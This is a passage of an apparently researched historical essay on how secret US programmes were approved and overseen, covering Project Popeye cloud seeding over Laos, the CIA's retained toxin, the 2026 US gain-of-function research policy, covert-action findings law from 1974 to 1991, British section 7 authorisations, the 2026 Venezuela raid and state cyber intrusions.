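The Defense Department needed the State Department's agreement to move Popeye from testing to operations. The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, reports that State approved the project provisionally. State's conditions were that the project remain under review, end if it became legally or politically controversial, and follow the existing guidelines for air operations in Laos. Pentagon officials saw these conditions as an attempt to kill the project. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, nevertheless sent the go-ahead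 on 25 February 1967, and operations began on 20 March.

The conditions proved weaker than the Pentagon had feared. One of the main grounds for ending Popeye was public controversy, which was unlikely until somebody exposed the secret project. Even then, somebody had to decide how much controversy was too much. The columnist Jack Anderson described the project in 1971, but the flights continued, and crews used more seeding material that year than in any other.

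In applying the existing guidelines for Laos, the United States also relied on an older permission from the Laotian government. Dennis Doolin, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, told the senators that the Laotian government had approved American efforts to cut the trail. The United States treated rainmaking as one of those efforts. As far as Doolin knew, nobody had informed Thailand, although the aircraft flew from there.

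American intelligence analysts had judged the danger to civilians slight. Few people lived in the target areas, and most of them had houses on stilts and small boats. The plan was to prolong the effects of a normal wet season without exceeding the rainfall of a heavy one. Soyster also said the operation probably affected less than 5% of the moisture in the air, too little to cause drought in neighbouring countries.

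It is less clear who gave final approval. The secretary of defence approved the operations, and information about them went to the White House, but Doolin could not find out whether officials there had approved the project or only received a report. Some of those involved had died. Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the briefing, asked for the names of anyone in the White House who had approved it, but the Defense Department had not supplied them by the time the committee published the transcript.

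### Six seasons of flights

Crews flew 2,602 missions before the project ended on 5 July 1972. The project cost about $3.6 million a year. Each "unit" in the table is one seeding charge dropped by the crews.

| Year | Flights | Units dropped | Changes to the authorised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 591 | 6,570 | Began with Laos and a small part of North Vietnam; extended in July, and to a valley in South Vietnam in September |
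| 1968 | 734 | 7,420 | New limits over North Vietnam in April; another area there added in September; all of it closed on 1 November |
| 1969 | 528 | 9,457 | None |
| 1970 | 277 | 8,312 | Boundaries within Laos redrawn |
| 1971 | 333 | 11,288 | None |
| 1972 | 139 | 4,362 | Parts of Cambodia and South Vietnam added; northern Laos removed |

The number of flights is a poor measure of the scale of the effort, because crews dropped about 11 units per flight in 1967 and 34 in 1971. The geographical limits were a more effective control. Seeding over North Vietnam stopped on the day Johnson announced a halt to the bombing there, and it never resumed, even after the bombing did.

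### Rain that nobody could measure

The military had few weather stations along the trail, so it could not precisely compare rainfall before and after seeding. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the project had raised rainfall in limited areas to as much as 30% above what forecasters would have expected. That estimate relied partly on theoretical calculations from the number of seeding units dropped.

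Soyster used June 1971 to illustrate the project's effectiveness. The crews judged that 1,275 of the 1,391 units dropped that month (92%) had succeeded. They counted a unit as successful if the cloud grew, even if no extra rain fell. Analysts listed 329 stretches of road and other routes that runoff from the seeded clouds could have reached, and reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on 46 of them (14%). This was a more demanding test, but natural rain could still have caused some or all of the damage.

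Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 enemy movements a week at the start of April and fewer than 900 by the end of June. The monsoon arrived between those dates. Two of the largest weekly falls in traffic came in June, one during a typhoon and the other in the busiest week of seeding. The timing is consistent with the project having worked, but one week of heavy seeding is not enough to separate its effect from that of the season.

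Soyster himself called the results "limited and unverifiable". The military had continued because the project seemed to help and cost little. Doolin was more dismissive, saying that if 21 inches of rain were already falling on an area and seeding added two more, he did not think anyone underneath would notice.

The same uncertainty helped to hide who was responsible, because annual rainfall naturally varied by more than anything the crews could produce. Crews of the larger aircraft recorded their flights as weather reconnaissance and filed real weather reports. An engineer looking at a washed-out road would have struggled to show that anyone had attacked it, let alone which country. In 1960, by contrast, Khrushchev had been able to display a pilot and pieces of a U-2 as evidence.

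This secrecy created a problem for the sponsor, because there was no clear way to tell whether the project had succeeded or failed. Officials who reviewed it each year had no result that would have justified stopping it, so its low price became a reason to continue.

Exaggerated claims were also difficult to disprove. Anderson's column, reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, reported that the cloudbursts had washed out some Laotian villages. Doolin denied any connection with the severe floods in North Vietnam and said there had been no rainmaking when they occurred. Weather Modification History's *The True History of Weaponized Weather and Operation Popeye in Southeast Asia* warns that the popular version is close to modern mythology. That caution applies equally to claims that Popeye changed the war and claims that it devastated villages.

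### What Congress heard

About 1,400 people had access to information about Popeye over its six years, but Doolin, whose job covered Southeast Asia, learned of it from Anderson's column. He asked whether it might be taking rain from Thai rice fields. His colleagues told him it was not and that he should not pursue the matter.

The Defense Department refused to answer Pell's questions on grounds of national security, according to The Texas Observer (1972). When Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee that spring, he would not discuss weather-control operations in Southeast Asia. The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, asked why he would talk freely about B-52 bombers over North Vietnam but not about weather control.

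On 18 April 1972 Laird told the committee that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam". Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* pointed out that aircraft could affect rainfall in such a small country without flying over it. Laird's statement was also false, because crews had dropped 1,115 units over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968.

Laird corrected it in a letter to Fulbright in January 1974, saying that he had only just learned of those flights. This may be true, because they had ended before he took office. But the secretary of defence received periodic reports on the project, so Laird very probably knew that it was still operating in Laos when he testified. Even apart from the factual error, his answer about North Vietnam gave the senators a misleading picture. The Defense Department kept his correction classified, and the public did not see it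 until the committee released the transcript in May 1974.

The Defense Department had told the chairmen of the four congressional committees responsible for the armed services and spending about the project, but not regularly. It had not told the government's arms control agency. In 1972 an interagency panel led by Herman Pollack of the State Department studied policy on weather modification and asked for information about Southeast Asia. The Defense Department refused because the project was classified. The panel therefore lacked the best evidence on military uses, and its study reached no conclusions about them.

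Seymour Hersh exposed the project more fully on the front page of the New York Times on 3 July 1972, and the last flight took place two days later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publicity finally ended the flights, as State's condition had provided. On 1 August, the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *International Aspects of Weather Modification* (1972) recorded that Nixon had made the committee responsible for guidelines on American weather modification.

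Accounts of who controlled Popeye still conflict. Cabinet (2001), an arts and culture magazine, attributes control to the CIA and the White House. The Pentagon witnesses in 1974 called it entirely a Defense Department operation. The magazine also quotes a description of an earlier CIA flight that seeded clouds over a demonstration. The Pentagon witnesses could not rule out such a flight, because they spoke only for their own department.

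### The 1977 convention

Pell wanted a treaty to ban weather warfare. In July 1973 the Senate passed his resolution, with a draft text that prohibited any environmental modification as a weapon of war, as well as research aimed at developing such weapons. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, argued in a statement to Pell's subcommittee that the ban was too broad, because forecasters, pilots and armies all use the same research on clouds. He also thought that some battlefield uses, such as clearing fog, might save lives, and that a treaty should concentrate on large-scale or lasting changes.

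The convention that governments began signing in May 1977 was similarly narrow. It prohibits hostile use of environmental modification against another party if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It does not prohibit research or keeping a capability ready, so a government can complete every step short of use without breaking the treaty.

Whether the convention would have covered Popeye is debatable. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. By Soyster's account, seeding could affect an area at most 20 miles across, or about 800 square kilometres, and the effect normally lasted half an hour and never more than about six hours. A large storm might therefore meet the area test, and a campaign to extend the wet season might meet the duration test. A state that complained would still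 have to show that somebody had caused the rain. Its complaint would go to the United Nations Security Council, where the major powers have vetoes.

The senators who examined the treaty clearly saw its link to the secret project. The volume of their October 1978 hearing on the treaty also contains a declassified transcript about the rainmaking, according to Moïse's *Vietnam War Bibliography* (2003).

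### Eleven grams of shellfish toxin

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army then had to destroy its stocks. Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland, also held agents and toxins for possible use by the CIA. No one had clearly arranged how to end this standby capability.

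The Army began with an inventory. A Defense Department official told the Church Committee that six laboratories at Fort Detrick were ordered on 9 January 1970 to list all their biological agents and munitions, and in later messages to list toxins too. But Nathan Gordon, who ran a chemistry branch at the CIA, had the agency's toxin moved to a storeroom in Washington. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the other poisons there counted as exempt from the president's order because they were not general weapons of war. After the move, the Army could destroy all its own stocks at Fort Detrick without destroying the CIA's toxin.

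Gordon testified to the Church Committee that nobody had told him of an instruction from the CIA's director or its head of covert operations to destroy the stock. Helms, the director at the time, said he had thought the agency's biological agents were stored only at Fort Detrick. Thomas Karamessines, who had run covert operations, agreed, according to a log of the televised hearings in the WPA Film Library's *NPACT coverage of Church Committee Hearings*. If they believed this, they had reason to assume that the Army would deal with the CIA's material along with its own.

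The mistake came to light in 1975, after investigators at the agency found records of the project. According to the CIA, people familiar with the work believed the stock had been destroyed, but nobody could find a document confirming it. A search of the agency's laboratory stores then turned up about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Gordon testified that he had accepted 5 grams of the toxin, less than half of what the searchers found.

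An order to destroy a weapon is harder to verify than an order to build one, because destruction leaves nothing to inspect unless somebody keeps a record. People could therefore believe for five years, without evidence, that the toxin had been destroyed. Nixon's order needed to reach the person who held the toxin, and someone outside that person's branch needed to check the inventory and witness the disposal. The CIA could also have asked for a ruling on whether the exemption applied, rather than leaving its own staff to interpret the order.

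The Church Committee published its hearings, titled "Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents", in the first volume of *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Helms called the episode "an aberration". There is no evidence that anyone used the retained toxin. Colby said that as far as he knew nobody had used any of the programme's weapons or poisons, but Time reported that he could not rule this out entirely because the agency had kept so few records, to protect the programme's secrecy.

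Colby also told the Church Committee of signs that CIA staff had destroyed records in November 1972. In a letter read out at the hearings, he explained that he had been thinking of records on drugs and on chemical and biological agents in general. His earlier answer is therefore not good evidence that anyone had destroyed the file on the shellfish toxin. Investigators looking into ZR/RIFLE, the CIA's assassination project, had also faced missing records and uncertain memories.

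### Reviewing dangerous pathogen research

Civilian scientists sometimes alter viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more dangerous. They may do this to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, or to test vaccines and drugs. But an accident could release the altered organism, and nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to make it. The most important decision therefore comes before the experiment.

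In 2017 the American government ended a three-year pause on funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Under the framework that replaced it, the funding agency had to identify proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. A committee in the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed those proposals before the agency decided whether to fund them.

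A policy issued in May 2024 combined this review with older rules on dual-use research. It required scientists to assess their own proposals first, then their institutions and the funding agency to do so, with department-level review for the riskiest work. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring a replacement. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a biological agent new and more dangerous properties, and to suspend work that might fall into that category.

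The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could also cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. After a review, an agency can still fund research that might lead to one of these outcomes.

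| Stage | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Lead scientist | Attest in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Before applying, if it might be | Lead scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution | Make an initial analysis of risks and benefits |
| Applying | A designated official at the institution | Certify that the application is accurate |
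| Under consideration for funding | Lead scientist and institutional panel | Write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category |
| Federal review | A single independent review body | Recommend a decision, normally within 90 days |
| Award | Funding agency | Decide whether to fund the work, and on what terms |
| During the work | Lead scientist and institutional panel | Check the plan at least once a year; stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have become prohibited |

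In a public emergency, or when national security is at stake, the head of a funding agency can request an expedited review after consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser. This procedure cannot be used to approve banned research.

The scientist who wants to do the experiment still makes the first judgement, much as the director did under the CIA's 1963 rules. The new policy has more ways to catch a bad decision. Funding agencies must look for risky proposals that applicants failed to identify, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists deny any such risk. A false statement can lead to a loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations.

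Few of these arrangements were due to start immediately. The policy sets deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions. By 16 January 2027, universities and other institutions must set up their panels and departments must issue their own guidance. Possibly dangerous work remains suspended until both the guidance and the review system exist, so the suspension will last into 2027 unless the departments finish early.

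In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such research. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virology, also welcomed it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He approved of the bans on mirror organisms and on experiments like those that adapted bird flu to spread in new hosts, and of the decision to place responsibility on the lead scientist.

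Other specialists fear that the policy will stop useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters the policy's purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The same report describes 40 projects suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. If that description is accurate, the suspensions have stopped a good deal of work that had little potential to start a pandemic.

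Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long called for tighter control, worries that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. His concern is reasonable because the policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review of work that could "potentially" have the same outcome, but gives no figure for the threshold between them. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Two careful scientists could therefore classify the same experiment differently, so one might abandon work for which the other would seek funding.

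The policy also has gaps that better wording would not close. It does not generally prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, but it applies once a proposal involves making one. Institutions with no federal funding need not follow it, although refusing could affect their chances of later federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require an act of Congress.

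## The president's signature and reports to legislatures since 1974

Until the end of 1974, no law required an American president to sign anything before the CIA tried to bring down a government. Congress changed the rules that year, after disclosures about the agency's work in Chile, and revised them in 1980 and 1991. The changes made it harder for a president to deny having approved an operation, but they did not give Congress a vote on whether it should go ahead. Scientists who seek federal money for risky pathogen research must now also sign a statement about its danger.

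### An inquiry that could not find the decision

The Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975. The committee held 60 days of hearings on assassination alone and collected more than 8,000 pages of testimony, but it could not establish whether any president had ordered the CIA to kill a foreign leader. It found that the evidence was consistent both with CIA officers acting without authority and with a president giving an order that was later hidden so that he could deny it.

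The records on the Congo, for example, did not settle whether Eisenhower had authorised a plot to kill Patrice Lumumba, the country's prime minister. In August 1960 Eisenhower spoke strongly against Lumumba at a meeting of the National Security Council. One staff member thought he had heard an order to kill Lumumba, but others who attended did not remember one. A week later Dulles cabled the CIA's local station that Lumumba's "removal" was "an urgent and prime objective", and the agency sent poison. The committee thought this sequence allowed a reasonable inference that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it made no formal finding because of the contrary testimony. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba in early 1961, apparently without American involvement.

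Helms and Harvey told the committee that they had not informed McCone of the plot against Castro because his predecessor, Dulles, had already approved it. The committee called this "floating" authorisation and rejected it, because a new director might judge the risks differently. It also criticised officials for relying on euphemisms and for treating approval of a broad aim as permission for any particular act. It concluded that presidents should have known about the plots, whether or not their subordinates had told them.

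Ford tried to keep these conclusions secret. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that he ticked an option for no report, but Church refused to withhold it. In February 1976, three months after publication, Ford issued an executive order banning political assassination by government employees. Church's committee had wanted Congress to make assassination a crime, since a later president can rewrite an executive order. The State Department notes that Ford's order also replaced the 40 Committee with an Operations Advisory Group, which had to hold formal meetings.

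### Chile, 1970

No one doubted that the US president had given an order on Chile, but its scope was disputed. On 4 September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the most votes in the presidential election but not a majority, so the Chilean congress had to choose the president on 24 October. The 40 Committee, which had already funded propaganda against Allende, now asked for a "cold-blooded assessment" of a military coup. The American ambassador, Edward Korry, replied that there was no real opportunity to work with the Chilean military, and the CIA thought a coup impossible.

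On 15 September Nixon nevertheless told Helms to stop Allende from taking office. Helms noted a chance of success of perhaps one in ten and a budget of $10 million, with more if necessary. The CIA was to work for a coup without telling the State Department, the ambassador or the 40 Committee. Karamessines, the agency's head of covert operations, testified that one concern was that State might object. This suggests that Nixon avoided the committee partly because it might have questioned his plan.

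The 40 Committee's own programme, known as Track I, continued and came to include encouraging a coup. In October, Korry received permission to offer the Chilean military more aid if somebody blocked Allende. The committee therefore knew the general policy, but it did not know about Track II, the CIA's direct dealings with the plotters.

Those plotters wanted to kidnap General René Schneider, the army's commander, because he opposed military intervention in politics. After two attempts failed, the CIA gave three submachine guns to officers who still planned to seize him. Middle-level CIA staff sent the weapons without consulting even the head of the programme. On 22 October kidnappers, apparently from another group, shot Schneider, and he died three days later. The Church Committee thought the kidnappers had probably not used the CIA's guns.

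Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, testified that the White House had called off the coup effort on 15 October. CIA officials testified that the White House knew about their later work and had therefore authorised it. No witness thought the agency needed permission for each step, so it was up to the White House to object, much as Kennedy would have had to cancel the Bay of Pigs landing to stop it. But Kennedy knew a landing was coming, whereas the committee could not establish what Nixon's staff knew after 15 October. A signed order listing the permitted acts and an end date would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

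### The 1974 amendment and its first test

Congress had practised a form of deniability too. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the CIA's overseers, said he would rather not have some information about the agency unless it was his duty to have it. According to the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the 40 Committee and its predecessors approved 33 covert projects in Chile between 1963 and 1974, and Congress received some kind of briefing on eight of them. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee responsible for the CIA did not meet at all in 1971.

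The Hughes-Ryan amendment of December 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, until the president found that "each such operation" was important to national security. The president also had to report each operation "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees of Congress. A president could no longer leave the decision to a group of deputies and claim not to have known. But the amendment did not require the finding to be in writing or the report to come before the operation.

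Angola was an early test of the 1974 requirement that presidents approve covert action and report it to Congress. In January 1975 the Ford administration decided to give covert political support to one faction in the country's conflict, and it notified senior members of six congressional committees. In July Ford added military aid and began supporting a second faction. By September the programme had reached $25 million. Senator Dick Clark, who chaired the subcommittee on Africa, took his objections to the full Foreign Relations Committee in November, and several members told the administration of their concern. Ford still approved another $7 million that month.

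Congress stopped the military aid in January 1976 by banning it in a defence spending law. The Church Committee concluded that the 1974 amendment had guaranteed Congress information about Angola but no control over it. That is fair, although Clark could hardly have organised the ban without the briefings. The staged approvals also helped him, because they were spread over most of a year and gave opposition time to form.

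The amendment also gave covert action a firmer legal basis. The 1947 law that created the CIA did not mention covert action, and that September the agency's own lawyer advised it not to undertake sabotage or subversion without Congress's knowledge and approval. After 1974 the CIA could argue that Congress had accepted covert action by regulating it. The committee thought this argument had considerable merit, although Harold Hughes, who sponsored the amendment, had called it a temporary arrangement.

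### Worldwide findings and memoranda of notification

Although the words "each such operation" seem to require a separate decision every time, late in Ford's presidency officials began using "worldwide" findings, which covered lower-risk operations in support of a broad policy wherever the CIA could carry them out. According to the State Department, the details were in documents called Perspectives, which the CIA drafted and State cleared. At first, these did not have to go back to the president. A worldwide finding therefore showed that he supported a goal, but not that he had considered what the CIA would do in a particular country. From 1978 the president authorised additions to these findings item by item, which restored some of the detail.

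Riskier operations needed their own finding or a memorandum of notification. Jimmy Carter's administration first used these memoranda to add more dangerous, much more expensive or more localised operations under a worldwide finding. Later administrations used them for significant changes to any finding, while a new covert action still required a new finding. For example, if a president had approved secret broadcasts against a hostile government, a plan to arm its opponents would be a significant change. Other departments would review the plan, the president would approve it in a memorandum, and the congressional intelligence committees would receive notice as they would for a finding.

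This procedure addresses a problem that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary who had helped to draft the 1947 law, described to the Church Committee. He said the CIA would get authority to go from point A to point B, and the people in charge would then assume that it covered C, D and possibly E. A memorandum requires a new decision before the CIA goes on to C, but only if somebody recognises that C is outside the original approval. Bundy thought CIA officers tended to stretch proposals "to the furthest limit of any authorization actually received".

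Standby capabilities were another weak point. During the 1960s the CIA built a worldwide network of journalists, politicians and other contacts it could use in future operations, and maintained it under annual directives that people outside the agency rarely saw. Under the directive for Chile in the 1972 fiscal year, the local station was to pay military figures who might "restrain and, perhaps, topple the Allende government", although the committee found no evidence that the station paid them. The committee wanted the White House to review such small projects together, by country or region. Presidents signed worldwide findings that covered many low-risk activities, but these findings were too general to reveal a directive like the one for Chile.

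In October 1980 Congress cut the number of committees entitled to notice to two, the intelligence committees of each chamber. The new law required the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" but stated that this gave them no right of approval. In extraordinary circumstances the president could limit advance notice to eight people, soon known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who gave no advance notice had to explain why and report "in a timely fashion". Under Carter the CIA usually notified Congress within 48 hours, but the law set no such limit.

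### Iran-Contra

Ronald Reagan's administration showed how long a president could delay "timely" notice to Congress. In 1985 it secretly helped Israel send American-made missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. That November an airline linked to the CIA carried a shipment of anti-aircraft missiles, although no finding covered the agency's role. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, insisted on a finding when he learned of the flight.

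John Poindexter, who became Reagan's national security adviser that December, later testified that Reagan signed the finding on 5 December. The finding ratified what officials had already done and included an instruction to the CIA's director not to inform Congress. A retroactive finding gives officers legal protection, but it cannot work as a stage of approval because the president can no longer refuse permission.

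On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, which allowed the United States to sell weapons to Iran through the CIA. It also ordered the agency's director not to tell Congress about the operation, and even the Gang of Eight heard nothing. The intelligence committees found out only after a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms deals in November, almost ten months later.

Members of the National Security Council staff had meanwhile diverted some of the profits to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, despite a congressional ban on military aid to them. No finding authorised this. Poindexter testified that he had approved the diversion himself and kept it from Reagan so that the president could deny knowing about it. He also admitted tearing up the December finding because it would embarrass Reagan. White House officials who were supposed to make the procedure work were now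 using the kind of deniability that the Church Committee had criticised at the CIA.

Juries convicted Poindexter and Oliver North, the staff member who had run much of the operation. Appeal courts overturned the verdicts because testimony that both men had given to Congress under immunity might have affected the trials. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials, including Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who was awaiting trial.

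### The 1991 act

Congress took almost five years to close the gaps the scandal had revealed. Justice Department lawyers argued in 1986 that the word "timely" gave the president virtually unlimited discretion over when to report. A bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee's documents required written findings except in emergencies. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill that would also have required notice to Congress within 48 hours, but it never became law.

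The act that did pass dates from 14 August 1991, according to the U.S. Code (2015). It applies to every part of the government, not only the CIA. The president must determine that an action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. As the U.S. Code now stands, the finding must be in writing, must name the agencies involved and cannot approve an action that has already happened. If an emergency leaves no time to write one, officials must record the decision immediately and produce a written finding within 48 hours. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress must receive the finding as soon as possible after approval and before the action starts.

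| Law | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Ryan amendment, 1974 | A presidential finding for each CIA operation, and a report to Congress | Unwritten findings; reports after the operation had begun |
| Intelligence Oversight Act, 1980 | Advance notice to two committees, or to eight leaders in extraordinary cases | Delayed notice with no fixed limit |
| Intelligence Authorization Act, 1991 | Written findings that cannot be retroactive; the rules cover all agencies | Delayed notice in rare cases; no congressional vote |

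The 48-hour limit applies to writing the finding, not to telling Congress. The act still allows a president to delay notice if he reports later and gives reasons. Bush expected any delay to last no more than a few days but claimed a constitutional right to withhold notice for longer. In 2010 Congress required written reasons for restricting notice to the Gang of Eight, and a review of the restriction after 180 days.

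### Johnson's ladder

Even a properly drafted finding does not show how much scrutiny an operation deserves. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for Church during the inquiry, suggested a way to judge this in *On Drawing a Bright Line for Covert Operations* (1992). He ranked secret operations on a "ladder of escalation", from routine work such as sharing intelligence, through propaganda, payments to political groups and supplies of arms, to assassination plots and secret wars. Thresholds divide the ladder into bands, so that officials can demand a stronger justification and more senior approval for more severe operations.

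Under the ladder, officials must describe the act they are proposing. An official who has to choose between "coup" and "assassination" cannot write only that the CIA will do something about Castro. The ladder also catches dangerous proposals that cost too little to reach a spending threshold.

The ladder's main weakness is that it ranks methods, while the harm also depends on where and how somebody uses them. Three submachine guns are a small supply of arms, but the CIA gave them to men who planned to kidnap the head of an army. Rainmaking is hard to rank because a deliberate attack on the environment sounds extreme, yet the effect of Project Popeye may have been too small to notice. The ladder also suggests that officials climb one rung at a time, but in Cuba the CIA moved from training guerrillas to preparing an invasion before anyone had clearly approved the change. Somebody also has to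 decide which rung a proposal belongs on, and if the sponsor decides, the ladder has the same defect as the CIA's 1963 rules.

### Britain's six-month authorisations

Section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a secretary of state, normally the foreign secretary, to authorise acts abroad for which intelligence officers could otherwise face criminal or civil liability in Britain. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their nature and likely consequences will be reasonable. The section originally covered MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and Parliament later extended it to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

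A British authorisation lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. In an urgent case a senior official can sign with the minister's express permission, but that approval expires within days. American law sets no expiry date for presidential findings, so an old one can remain in force until a president ends it. The British rule prevents the kind of open-ended authority that Helms and Harvey relied on, at least if ministers take renewal seriously.

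Parliament has a smaller role than Congress. Ministers do not have to notify Parliament's intelligence committee of each authorisation before officers act on it. The committee does most of its work after the event. An independent commissioner reviews how ministers use the power. One authorisation can also cover a whole class of acts, which raises the same difficulty as a worldwide finding.

In 2004 British officials contributed to the detention of Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife and to their transfer to Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, Belhaj opposed. In 2016 prosecutors decided that they had too little evidence to charge a British official over this. They stated that he had sought political authority for some of his actions, but not through a formal written process. The government apologised to the couple in 2018, and nobody stood trial.

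### Venezuela, 2025 to 2026

On 15 October 2025 the New York Times reported that Trump had authorised the CIA to carry out covert action in Venezuela, and he confirmed it to reporters the same day. He cited drug trafficking and claimed that Venezuela had sent prisoners to the United States. He would not say whether the CIA had authority to act personally against Nicolás Maduro, the country's president. Trump's confirmation made it much harder for the United States to deny responsibility for any later sabotage or attack, although he revealed nothing about what the CIA was allowed to do.

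American forces were already openly attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. By 20 November they had killed more than 80 people, according to the National Security Archive. The archive also cited press reports that government lawyers were preparing to argue that Maduro was a legitimate target. In late December American news organisations attributed a drone strike on a Venezuelan dock to the CIA.

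On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. According to press accounts, CIA officers had tracked Maduro's movements for months. The administration did not tell Congress about the raid in advance, and Trump said members might have leaked the plan. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the raid as a law-enforcement operation with military support.

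The American law on findings does not cover every step in such a campaign. The CIA needs a finding for covert action, but a president can order an open military raid under other powers, even if intelligence officers have helped to prepare it. Notifying Congress of the secret stage therefore did not guarantee that it would be notified before the raid, the most consequential stage. On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution restricting further military action in Venezuela. Republican leaders blocked it the following week with the vice-president's casting vote.

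### Does the signature restrain anyone?

Covert action was already declining before presidents had to sign for it. The Church Committee found that the number of CIA projects fell by half between fiscal years 1964 and 1968, so Hughes-Ryan does not explain the whole reduction. Its deterrent effect is also hard to measure, because abandoned proposals rarely become public. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive argues that publication of the assassination report ended officially sanctioned killings of foreign leaders for nearly half a century. If he is right, exposure and an explicit ban probably did more to stop these killings than the signature requirement, since a finding can record approval of almost anything.

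Iran-Contra gives some evidence that officials fear a written record. Poindexter would not have destroyed the December finding if he had thought it harmless. But when McMahon demanded a finding, the president signed one and the arms shipments continued. Nixon would probably have signed a finding on Chile too, since he gave the order in front of three senior officials. A duty to notify Congress would have hindered him more, because he was already trying to avoid objections from his own State Department.

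Reporting covert operations to legislators has worked better than requiring the president's signature, as Angola showed, but its effect depends on who receives the report. A full committee can debate an operation, gather votes against it and cut off its money. If only eight leaders are told, and they are sworn to secrecy, they can object to the president but cannot easily persuade colleagues to oppose an operation they are not allowed to describe.

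The signature's most dependable effect is to protect the people who carry out the order from legal liability. This helps accountability to some extent, because it gives a cautious officer a reason to insist on a document naming the person who decided. It does not ensure that this person is punished. Reagan signed the January 1986 finding, but the officials charged over Iran-Contra were his subordinates.

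## Cyber operations since 2006

The American law on findings does not cover intelligence gathering or traditional military activity, and officials can describe an intrusion into a foreign computer network as either. A team that wants to be able to shut down a foreign power station usually has to break into its network long before anyone decides to shut it down, whereas the A-12 could stand by in Nevada without entering another country.

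### Standby inside somebody else's network

Operators need time to find a way into a system, learn how the equipment works and prepare a program that will affect it. They can lose their access whenever the owner replaces a machine or updates its software. In the port example, the "deploy" step would therefore have to come before the team was ready.

Ben Buchanan, an American political scientist, argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that such intrusions can frighten a target even when the intruder means no harm. States break into foreign networks to prepare attacks, but also to learn who is planning to attack them. An intruder can steal information now and might cause damage later, so a target that discovers one has good reason to assume the worst and break into the intruder's networks in return, which alarms the intruder.

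American definitions support part of this argument. The White House's October 2012 directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (PPD-20), defined "cyber collection" as secret intelligence gathering that included "information that can be used for future operations". If the US government's own definition of spying covered preparation for attack, a foreign engineer examining an intrusion could hardly tell one from the other.

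Sceptics doubt that the fear leads to escalation. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, sees most cyber conflict as a contest between spies, which governments expect and largely tolerate. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that rivals in constant contact develop tacit limits. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out that access is hard to gain and effects are often modest, so cyber attacks are poor tools for escalating a crisis. No publicly known intrusion has started a war, which counts against the most alarming reading of Buchanan.

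A target can also sometimes work out what an intruder wants. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage in a crisis, partly because these networks offered little worth spying on. This weakens Buchanan's claim that intentions are hard to read, but an official approving a standby capability still faces the risk that a target will correctly understand the intrusion and treat it as a threat for that reason.

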